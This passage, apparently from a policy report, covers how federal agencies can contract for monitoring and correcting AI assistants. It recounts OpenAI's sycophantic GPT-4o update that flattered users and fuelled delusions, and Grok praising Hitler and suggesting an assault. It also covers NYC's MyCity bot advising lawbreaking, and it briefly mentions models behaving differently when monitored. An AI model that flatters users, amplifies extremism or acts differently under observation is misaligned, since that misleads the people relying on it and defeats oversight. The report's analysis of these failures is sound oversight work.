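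The problems also affected customers very differently depending on where they bought Claude. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The foreign characters never appeared on either service. When Anthropic published its account, it had finished rolling out the routing fix on its own platforms and Vertex AI but was still rolling it out on Bedrock. An agency that buys through a cloud provider therefore needs measurements from that provider's service and should ask when each fix will be applied there.

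Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protected users' privacy but kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The company has since developed more sensitive tests. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service and build tools for investigating feedback while preserving privacy.

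This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check its figures or its statement that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Its description of the failed monitoring is more convincing, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its own tests.

### The conflict between monitoring and "eyes off" data

Government contracts can further restrict engineers' access to data. GSA's March 2026 draft clause required "eyes off" handling of government data, meaning the vendor's staff could read it only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. The vendor had to keep such access to a minimum, log and justify each instance, and let the government see the log.

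This rule is sensible for conversations that may contain bank details or medical histories, but its exception for incidents is awkward. A vendor has to know about an incident before its staff may read the answers, yet reading the answers is often how it would find out. GSA also didn't define "incident" in this rule. Elsewhere in the draft, it used the definition from a federal information security law, which might not cover a week of wrong filing deadlines.

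The vendor's duty to evaluate outputs didn't cover those produced for the government, which GSA defined broadly. They included logs, metadata, anonymised data and derivative data, so redacting or summarising a conversation wouldn't have exempted it from the restrictions. Only technical data with no government content or context, such as processing times, fell outside the definition. A vendor could use these data to detect that the benefits assistant had slowed down, but not that it was giving bad advice.

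GSA let an ordering agency expressly relax the eyes-off rule. The parties to an order could revise the data-handling terms, but the provision that allowed this didn't cover the terms on evaluation. An agency that wanted the vendor to check real answers would therefore have needed a separate monitoring term as well as permission to read the data.

According to Alston & Bird, the June draft still treated everything the model generated under the contract as government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the final version excludes "technical system-level generated information" from outputs. This should make it easier for vendors to keep basic performance records.

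But the final clause also defines a new category, Government Usage Context. It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities or workloads. A nightly count of an enforcement office's prompts contains no confidential text, but a sudden rise might reveal that the office is preparing a raid. The contract should therefore state which usage records the vendor may keep and what it may do with them.

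It is unconfirmed whether the final clause kept the eyes-off rule or the exclusion of government outputs from evaluation, so a buyer should check for both before relying on a vendor's monitoring plan.

### Monitoring with little or no access to government data

The vendor can install its classifier or grader in the agency's own computing environment, where the software checks the week's 10,000 answers and sends back only totals by topic and model version. Wong and colleagues did something similar with hospital records, where each health system ran the analysis on its own patients and the researchers combined the results without sharing patient data between sites. The agency still has to pay for the computing and provide people to read a sample of answers to measure the grader's mistakes. Reading 300 answers a week at six minutes each would take 30 hours.

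If the vendor needs to see actual conversations, the agency can remove personal details from a small sample and authorise the vendor in writing to use it. This works well for faults in tone or format, but less well for eligibility advice, because the details that identify a claimant often also decide the claim. If the agency blanks out a birth date, the vendor can't tell whether the assistant applied the age limit correctly. Substituting another date that leads to the same decision would be better, though it takes more work.

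Synthetic queries are invented questions that resemble real ones. Because they contain no claimant's data, the vendor can send them to the live service day and night and read every reply. It should send them by the same route as the public's questions and start a new session for each. On Anthropic's service, follow-up messages tended to return to the same server. With a 0.8% routing fault, a test of 300 questions in one session would therefore have about a 99% chance of never reaching a faulty server. In 300 separate sessions, the chance of at least one misrouted question would be about 91%, though the reply to it might look normal.

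The agency can find unusual faults by looking at what applicants actually ask, then report them to the vendor. GSA's March draft required vendors to give agencies a way to report operational concerns without classifying them as incidents. It also let the government share its own test results with vendors to help them fix problems. But if feedback contained confidential government data, the vendor could use that feedback only to perform that contract. An agency that quotes a real conversation may therefore prevent the vendor from using the report to improve the product for other customers.

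A better report would use a version of the question with invented facts, which staff had tested to confirm that it produces the same fault. It should also give the time, the platform, the model version and how many attempts failed out of, say, ten. Anthropic said it had no clear way to connect online complaints with its recent changes, and the time and platform of each failure would have narrowed the search.

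Some faults will still require an engineer to read real conversations. The agency can plan for that by defining an incident in the contract as any breach of an agreed limit, including the 1% limit on wrong eligibility advice. If the agency's weekly sample shows that 3% of answers about the carers' grant are wrong, it could give two named engineers five days' access to that week's conversations about the grant, with a log of everything they open.

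## How faults in deployed systems were corrected

Once an engineer knows why the benefits assistant gives wrong advice about the carers' grant, someone still has to choose a repair. The cause may be the model, its instructions or an outdated web page, and a repair in the wrong place can hide the fault without removing it.

### What each kind of correction can repair

| Correction | What it involves | What it can repair | What it leaves |
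|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Software blocks or replaces certain answers before anyone sees them | Content with a recognisable form, such as a slur or an account number | A wrong deadline, which looks just like a right one |
| Changed instructions | The vendor rewrites the standing instructions that go to the model with every question | Tone, format and simple rules | Strong tendencies from the model's training |
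| Corrected source documents | Staff fix the pages from which the assistant takes its facts | An outdated rule on a page | Answers in which the model misreads the page |
| Rollback | The vendor restores an earlier version | A fault that arrived with the new version | Drift, and faults that the earlier version shares |
| Retraining | The developer trains the model further, or again from scratch | Tendencies in the model itself | Faults in the software around the model |
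| Restricted functions | The vendor removes a topic or a tool | Harm that depends on that topic or tool | People's need for the missing service |
| Suspension or withdrawal | The agency switches the system off for a time, or for good | Nothing, though it stops further harm | The cause, and the work the system was doing |

A filter or a new instruction doesn't change the model itself, and an instruction applies to every conversation, including those that were going well. An assistant told to keep its answers short may stop rambling but also stop mentioning the income limit. Filters and instructions are still useful because a vendor can often add them within hours, while it works on a better fix.

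Many assistants search a set of documents for relevant passages and give these to the model along with the question. If an agency's page on a carers' grant gives an old deadline, the agency can correct it without waiting for the vendor. If the page is right but the answer is wrong, staff can paste the relevant passage into the question and ask again. A correct answer suggests that the search missed the page, while another wrong answer suggests that the model can't read the passage properly.

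Rollback is possible only if somebody has kept the old instructions, filters and search software as well as the old model. It also undoes whatever the new version got right. Suppose the vendor's spring version gives an April deadline that has since moved to June. The summer version gives the June date but tells some applicants that they qualify when they don't. Rolling back stops the wrong answers about eligibility but brings back the April deadline. The agency should therefore put its test questions to the old version and check the answers against the current rules before the rollback or, in an emergency, straight after it.

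Retraining can change a tendency that filters only hide, but it usually takes longer and can introduce new faults. Removing a tool, such as access to case records, is cruder but more dependable. Removing a topic is less precise than removing a tool, because software still has to classify each question by topic.

None of these repairs helps people who have already acted on a wrong answer. If 300 applicants got the wrong deadline, the agency has to find them in its logs and write to them.

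### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions.

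OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, various signals score them, and the training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

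Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But that trial also counted thumbs-up ratings, so it favoured the same agreeable answers as the training did. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

This should worry any agency that plans to pay a vendor according to user satisfaction. An applicant told she qualifies for a grant will probably rate the assistant higher than one told she doesn't, though neither yet knows whether the answer was right.

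OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Some users had the faulty version for about five days. VentureBeat links the rollback to widespread complaints, while OpenAI lists user feedback as one of several signals it was watching, so it is unclear whether the company or its users noticed the problem first.

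The 24-hour limit on rollback in the benefits contract looks realistic by comparison, provided that the vendor still has the old version. OpenAI still had its old version, and its service was much larger.

OpenAI's account gives no before-and-after score for sycophancy, and the company's release process had no test for it at the time. The main evidence that the repair worked is that OpenAI returned to a version whose behaviour it already knew. It then started adding tests for sycophancy and promised to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a launch. Previously, it had used its tests for those problems mostly to track progress. An agency should ask a vendor which of its tests can stop a release, because a long list of tests may include few that can.

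No contract appears to have played a part in the correction. A requirement for advance notice might not have helped, because OpenAI expected the update's effect to be subtle and so didn't announce it proactively. Under a clause like the Energy Department's, a vendor that honestly misjudged an update in this way would send no notice. OpenAI has since said it will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. That is a better rule for a contract because it doesn't depend on the vendor predicting an update's effect correctly.

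The company's first explanation was much less useful. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a post that Willison (2025) called relatively thin. The details that would help another buyer, including the testers' doubts, came out a few days later. Buyers could use their contracts to ask for that level of detail after every serious fault.

### Grok's antisemitic replies

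xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some software upstream of the bot, and this reactivated old instructions. They told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. If the post was extremist, the reply could be too.

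xAI said that it saw bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. But the change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which means until about 3 p.m. At least three hours therefore passed between discovery and shutdown, whereas the benefits contract allows one hour to cut off case records after a leak.

xAI's own monitoring probably did not find the fault first. That evening Grok's account said that xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited X's users with helping the company identify problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

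xAI deleted posts, added a filter for hate speech and paused the bot's replies. It then looked for the cause through ablation, in which engineers remove parts of a system and see whether the fault disappears. This led them to the three instructions. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions. It later told members of Congress that it had added tests before release too. Neither Engadget nor Jewish Insider, which obtained the company's letter to Congress, reports any results from tests after the repair.

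xAI's accounts of the cause don't fit together neatly. In the letter, sent in August, its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the fault "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that the underlying model and other services using it were unaffected. But on 12 July Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had posted that he had spent hours on Grok's instructions and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The news site Maginative reproduces his post. Musk was complaining about how hard it was to keep Grok away from two political extremes, so both statements could be true. Deleting three instructions may have ended the outburst without curing whatever made the model so ready to follow them.

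Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had expected a lasting fix to require retraining. In Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, she called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". She suspected that xAI had quietly released its next model, Grok 4, but the company's later explanation doesn't support this. Her general point about retraining still holds, and Musk's complaint supports it.

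Two months earlier, in May, Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company then published the prompt, which lets outsiders see the instructions but didn't stop a different change from activating bad ones in July. A vendor that reports a correction should show that it has fixed both the particular fault and the weakness that allowed it.

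### What federal agencies did about Grok

Days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received similar contracts. Jewish Insider reports that a group of House Democrats then asked the Pentagon whether Musk could alter its version of Grok by himself, what would prevent unauthorised changes and whether anyone had audited the product. An agency should have the answers to such questions written into the contract before it signs.

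GSA was more hesitant. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that the terms for selling Grok to the government were marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". By mid-August a reseller had dropped its federal listing for Grok, and GSA had launched USAi without Grok. Wired's sources said that GSA had also abandoned a larger deal because of the posts. GSA replied that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

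Later that month Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, reportedly emailed staff that Grok had to go "back on the schedule ASAP per the WH" (White House). Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes the email, which Wired obtained. GSA announced its 42-cent agreement with xAI on 25 September.

According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025), an official said that GSA's safety team had by then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systemic bias, tried to reproduce the reported faults and looked for their root cause. GSA's data office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. The official didn't say whether the team had reproduced any of the faults. If Lim was right that the fault lay in the bot's connection to X, tests of the model alone might never have shown it, and passing them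 would have been little evidence that the repair had worked.

GSA staff were still worried about Grok in early 2026. An internal report found that its failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Without external safeguards, the model was too ready to do what people asked, which fits Musk's diagnosis better than Lim's. Largely because of safety concerns, GSA kept Grok off USAi, the government platform where federal employees can try AI models, but left it on the purchasing schedule, so agencies could still buy it.

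Grok had meanwhile caused another scandal by producing sexual images of people without their consent. The legal publication Lawfare pointed out that, under federal policy, agencies should reassess an AI system that presents a serious risk rather than rely on an earlier approval. Federal use of Grok still seems to have grown. In late September 2026 Musk shared a post saying that Grok was helping to power America.gov, the government's new AI website, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026).

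None of these accounts describes an agency using a contract term to make xAI fix anything. GSA's strongest leverage was withholding a deal xAI wanted, and the reported White House order would have removed most of that leverage.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023, on Microsoft's Azure AI service, to answer business owners' questions using information from more than 2,000 city web pages. On 29 March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that it was advising businesses to break the law. It had said, for example, that employers could take their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. No update was known to have caused the fault, and rollback was little use because nobody had identified an earlier version that gave reliable answers.

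The city first corrected the page around the chatbot, which within days described the bot more prominently as "a beta product" and told users not to treat its responses as legal advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that a reporter then asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it replied that it could. In tests described in Offenhartz's *New York City’s AI chatbot* (2024), the bot also suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve rat-bitten cheese.

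A disclaimer shouldn't count as a correction, and one sentence in the contract can rule it out. Adding a disclaimer leaves the answers as wrong as before and makes the user responsible for checking them.

Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems but refused to take the chatbot down in the meantime. Microsoft said it was working with city employees to make the answers accurate and base them on official documents. The city improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the bot would accept, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In March 2025 the city expanded the bot's scope by adding material from 311, its general information service.

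The city's elected auditor tested the chatbot again in 2025. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a question about business rubbish, to which the bot replied that it could only discuss city government. When auditors repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. It gave no useful answer about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" but could help when they wrote "5 year old kid". Finding these faults required repeating questions and using non-standard English.

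The technology office replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate every week. But it had divided by the number of questions recorded in one category instead of the number people had asked. The auditors recalculated the figures for August 2025 and got 84.8% to 92.7%. For example, if people ask 1,000 questions and 874 get accurate answers, counting only 920 of the questions raises the score from 87.4% to 95%. The office had also left out answers it had marked as having "Room for Improvement".

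Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 people left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, of which 50 were negative. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative. The office instead reported negative feedback as about 2.25% of all responses, which treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Neither figure is an error rate, because the 70 people who chose to leave a rating are not a random sample.

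The office's weekly report for August recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors easily found some. The office offered a one-page summary from 2023 as evidence of adversarial testing. It disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one for more structured testing, and maintained that it already tested the bot properly.

A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the chatbot. In January 2026, while looking for savings, he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), he chose it as an example of his predecessor's waste. A member of his transition team had seen the press reports and suggested the cut. By 4 February, more than 22 months after the first report, the city had taken the chatbot down, with a note that its "beta test has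 ended".

It is unknown what part, if any, a contract played. The city's master agreement with Microsoft is not public, according to AI Now Institute's *NYC Council Testimony AI Now MyCity Portal September 2024* (2024). Matthew Fraser, the city's technology commissioner, told a council hearing that his own staff maintained the chatbot and that the city paid the vendor for licences, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). If so, a duty on Microsoft to correct its product might not have covered the parts that needed fixing. An agency that builds a chatbot on a rented model acts as its own integrator, so it needs thresholds and deadlines for its own staff as well as for the vendor.

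### Who found the faults

Grok's fault became public within a day and GPT-4o's within a few days, but MyCity's took about five months. Anyone could see that something was wrong when Grok praised Hitler. GPT-4o's flattery was harder to spot in one conversation, though many users noticed the change in tone. MyCity's unlawful advice about tips looked like any other answer to readers who didn't know employment law, and reporters found it by checking the rules. Most faults in a benefits assistant would also be hard to spot without knowing the rules.

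The vendor's monitoring was not clearly the first to detect the fault in any of the three cases, or at Anthropic, where users were complaining about worse answers weeks before the company identified its infrastructure faults. But these cases are a poor guide to how often vendors find faults first, because a problem that a vendor notices and fixes quickly usually leads to no news story or public apology. The cases also involve chatbots open to the public. Reporters can't easily test a system that only caseworkers use, and a screenshot can't show a slow decline in accuracy.

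For the same reason, nobody should treat 16 hours, five days or 22 months as a typical repair time.

### What an advance definition would have changed

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged flattery. But OpenAI had no release test for it with a pass mark, so it had to weigh a few testers' unease against good scores on everything else. For the benefits assistant, the agency could write 200 questions in which the applicant states a false belief about the rules, and set a limit on how often the assistant may agree. A version like the April update would probably have failed such a test before anyone used it.

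A definition of unacceptable behaviour would have done little to clarify the problem with Grok, because xAI itself called the behaviour horrific. A rule that allowed no such behaviour and required staff to switch the bot off within an hour could still have saved time, because they wouldn't have had to decide whether the problem was serious enough to justify that while they looked for its cause.

A definition of unacceptable behaviour could have made the most difference in New York. The mayor treated wrong answers as a normal part of new technology, and the technology office and the auditors couldn't agree on how to count them. The city could have promised at launch that the chatbot would answer at least 95% of all questions accurately, and that the city would withdraw it after three months in which it missed that target. By the auditors' figures, the chatbot was below 95% throughout August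 2025. City Hall could still have ignored the rule, since the city both ran the system and assessed its results, but it would have had to do so openly. An outside body such as the Comptroller would be a better judge of the results.

It is unconfirmed whether any agency used a contract in 2026 to make a vendor correct an AI system. GSA's clause took effect only on 19 October. An agency that used it successfully might have no reason to publish the correspondence, and the vendor would have good reason not to. An agency may therefore have already tested these terms without others being able to learn from it.

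An agency can at least prevent this lack of information about its own systems by requiring the vendor to log every correction that affects the service, including those made before anyone complained. Each entry would give the date the fault began, who noticed it, what the vendor changed, and the test results before and after.

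## What audits and surveys say about practice

Auditors can read the contracts for AI systems that nobody has complained about and question the officials who run them, whereas press reports and company apologies describe faults that became public. For its April 2026 report on AI purchases, GAO interviewed officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA), and at GSA. The 13 purchases it examined closely came from all of these agencies except Commerce, where it looked mainly at NIST's work for the whole government.

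GAO picked the 13 cases for variety, so they don't show how common a problem is across government. The 44 contracts and agreements behind them date from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB issued M-25-22. They show how agencies bought AI without that memorandum, but not whether its advice helps.

### Contracts with too little to enforce

Maven is a military program that searches images for potential targets, which people then assess. The Defense Department first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements, because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. Officials told GAO that they then couldn't hold vendors accountable for the work due each week. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements for the models before awarding follow-on contracts.

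A loose first contract can be reasonable when nobody yet knows what a good result looks like, but the agency will need a second contract fairly soon. Maven's officials also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases, which limits how much an agency spends under weak terms.

FEMA couldn't require the vendor of its planning tool to run tests after the contract award. In February 2026, Homeland Security officials told GAO that FEMA had retired the tool. GAO doesn't link the retirement to the missing tests.

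When GSA was buying software to track building maintenance, the vendor offered a customer-service chatbot as an added feature, and GSA acquired it without having asked for one. An agency that never set requirements for a chatbot has no agreed standard for judging whether its answers are acceptable. GAO warns that leaving AI terms out of such vendor-led purchases raises the risk of unexpected costs and declining reliability. An agency could reduce that risk by keeping any new AI feature switched off until it and the vendor have agreed on limits for the feature.

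GSA was more careful with USAi, its platform of chat models. It tests new versions repeatedly, runs reliability tests on several products before awarding multi-year contracts, and reuses contract terms that worked in earlier purchases. GAO reports no test scores and no example of GSA rejecting or rolling back a model because of a test. USAi is therefore good evidence that an agency can test models regularly, but not that the tests lead to corrections.

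NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Each agency therefore needs people who can design its own tests, and such people are scarce. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, relies on specialists to oversee the vendor of a tool that detects unusual network activity. Its officials said that trouble getting access to data scientists and security experts had delayed their purchasing.

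Officials at all five agencies reported problems with expertise, contract requirements and testing. They were unanimous partly because GAO selected the problems that most of the agencies had raised and then checked whether the others had them too, and people tend to agree when an auditor asks if something is difficult.

### Lessons that agencies didn't record

VA developed a tool called SoKAT to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. It retired SoKAT in January 2023, before putting it into production, because the tool didn't improve on existing ones enough to justify the extra cost. The decision seems sound, but officials didn't document what they had learned. VA has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention, so another team could pay to discover the same weaknesses.

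FEMA officials found that their damage-assessment tool had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not record this feedback. GAO reports both that FEMA chose to continue with the vendor for another 12 months and that it has retired the tool, but does not reconcile the two statements. Without a record, other FEMA staff who use the same vendor after the next hurricane won't know to test whether the vendor has fixed the problem.

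GAO recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and VA each change their policies to require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to the repository that GSA runs for all agencies. All four agreed. As of September 2025, their policies had no such requirement, and officials said that was why they hadn't collected and submitted the lessons.

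After publishing the report, GAO listed all four recommendations as open, pending confirmation of what each agency had done. Homeland Security had promised new guidance by July. k4i's *The Federal Government's AI Amnesia Problem* gives VA's target as 1 August and reports that Defense and GSA set no public date. It is unconfirmed whether any of these agencies has finished.

These recommendations would help agencies write better monitoring terms, but they don't require anyone to monitor. An agency could note that a chatbot contract has no error limit and still renew it without adding one.

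### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues asked people who monitor AI systems what makes it hard. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 people. These add up to 216, although the paper gives a total of over 250. They also collected 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments and extracts from the papers by theme.

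The result was six categories of monitoring. The table shows how each one applies to the benefits assistant and lists one of the difficulties that participants or papers reported for it.

| Category | What it checks | Example for the benefits assistant | A reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of eligibility answers that are wrong | Few reliable sets of correct answers |
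| Operations | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Replies that time out on some servers | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether people can understand the system and get good results from it | Caseworkers who stop checking its advice | Little research on how users change their behaviour |
| Security | Whether attackers or users can misuse it | Attempts to make it open another claimant's file | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
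| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and policies | Logs kept for as long as the law requires | Rules that keep changing and differ from place to place |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects are good for people | Fewer eligible people applying for a grant | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

A contract that sets only an error rate covers only the first row. An agency doesn't need a threshold for every row, but it can use the table to check for anything it has left out. Human factors deserve particular attention because they made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the extracts from papers, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected them.

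Several firms may handle a single answer, so the records an agency needs to investigate a fault may be scattered across their logs. If an applicant gets the wrong deadline, for example, the website's log may hold the question, the integrator's log may hold the page the assistant consulted, and the developer's log may hold the model version. Unless the records share a request number, staff may be unable to match them. The agency can require that number in the contract, which is much cheaper than trying to match the records after a fault.

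Correct answers are often missing too, and a vendor has little reason to pay for them. One participant said that nobody will build monitoring unless customers want it enough to pay extra. Others mentioned a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said that much of the relevant information was proprietary. A firm that discloses a fault risks losing business to a rival that keeps quiet about the same one. An agency can remove this disadvantage by making reports a condition of payment for every bidder.

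Participants also asked more basic questions about who should monitor, who should repair a fault and whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. One complained that the plan after detecting an anomaly was unclear. A contract can settle all of these questions for one system without waiting for a national standard, which NIST hasn't proposed here. *New Report*, its March 2026 announcement, presents the findings as a guide for future research and invites comments on how NIST could help.

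The workshops can't show how common these problems are. NIST invited the participants to the two smaller events and took notes instead of making recordings. It also asked directly about gaps, barriers and concerns, so participants whose monitoring worked well had fewer chances to say so.

GAO and NIST both heard that agencies lack experts, accepted tests and clear performance requirements. But their evidence overlaps, because officials from Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and GSA took part in both studies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) is a more independent check on the shortage of experts. Brookings counted 318 federal technical job listings that specified AI skills in 2024. It found only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise between January 2025 and the report's publication in April 2026.

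### What agencies report about monitoring

Federal agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must list their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) asks whether each system came from a vendor. For fully deployed high-impact uses, it also asks whether there is "a process to conduct ongoing monitoring" for harm to performance, security, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

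Because this question is multiple choice, an agency can truthfully answer yes without saying whether it or the vendor does the monitoring, how often anyone measures, what error rate they found or whether they corrected anything. An agency might consider yes a fair answer even if its vendor only emails a usage chart once a year. Three more boxes on the form, for the date of the last measurement, the result and the last correction, would provide far more information.

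Even so, many entries lack an answer. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, from the data site AI Analytics, tallied OMB's combined file for 2025, which lists 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact.

| Answer on ongoing monitoring | High-impact uses | Share of 445 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 40 | 9% |
| In progress | 87 | 20% |
| Not stated | 318 | 71% |

The 71% of uses without an answer overstates the problem, because the 445 include uses still in development or testing, for which agencies don't have to answer the question. A blank also doesn't necessarily mean that monitoring is absent. Agencies described monitoring as established for only 31% of the 127 uses with an answer. Most of the other 87 were probably in service before their monitoring was ready, since the question is for deployed systems. Agencies still had until 3 April 2026 to put monitoring in place, so this wasn't necessarily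 a breach.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. That figure covers all the safeguards, so a system with good monitoring but no answer about appeals would count as lacking information. Brookings also found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details. If the same is true of the rest, most deployed federal AI depends on terms negotiated with a vendor.

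Counts of agencies and AI use cases vary by source. Brookings reports 41 agencies and 69% growth in use cases since 2024, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 56 agencies and 105% growth, from what appears to be a lower 2024 total. Some inventory entries are too vague to use. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Justice Department described an FBI tool's output only as "text". In December 2023, GAO had already found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it checked.

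### Meeting the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had to bring their high-impact systems up to the minimum standards by 3 April 2026 or stop using them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about this for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The VA said it had complied, and it filled in the risk section for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had moved four others back to development or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short.

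A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its updated inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted an update.

An agency can also avoid the monitoring duty by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may have been right, since a tool that drafts meeting notes has little need for an appeals process, but the definition leaves a lot to judgement. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies decided that 110 uses presumed to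 be high-impact were not, often because the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this could be hard to judge when people and software decide together.

Two parts of the same department can disagree about which AI uses are high-impact. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement didn't classify uses as high-impact if their output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled similar uses high-impact, while noting that the output wasn't the sole basis for action. By AI Analytics' count, 215 of the 367 uses reported by Veterans Affairs (59%) are high-impact, compared with two of 447 at Health and Human Services. Veterans Affairs treats patients directly, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

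Formal waivers are rare by comparison. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after deciding in writing that applying it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That waiver covered the independent review, not the monitoring, and the Energy Department had classified the tool as not high-impact anyway.

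The small number of waivers is therefore poor evidence that agencies are meeting the standards. A waiver lifts only the safeguards it names and must be justified publicly, whereas reclassifying a system as not high-impact removes every safeguard that came with the label. Anyone checking an agency's compliance should look first at the uses that are no longer labelled high-impact.

Written plans are also incomplete evidence. Agencies had until 30 September 2025 to publish plans for complying with M-25-21, and FedScoop found about 20 plans and 14 AI strategies across 22 agencies. Plans describe what agencies intend to do, so even a full set wouldn't show whether anyone was monitoring a system.

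### What inspectors general found

Inspectors general, the auditors inside federal departments, can compare an agency's statements with its records and its staff's behaviour. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) reports that VA's inspector general found staff drafting clinical notes with two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, without the safeguards for high-impact AI. VA had compared the chatbots to search engines. Doctors can check the source when they look up a drug, but a mistake in a clinical note can mislead the next doctor who treats the patient.

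VA may still have been right in April when it said it had complied, for the 90 systems on its list, but that list probably didn't include the chatbots' use for clinical notes. Monitoring therefore has to cover what people use a system for as well as how often it is wrong.

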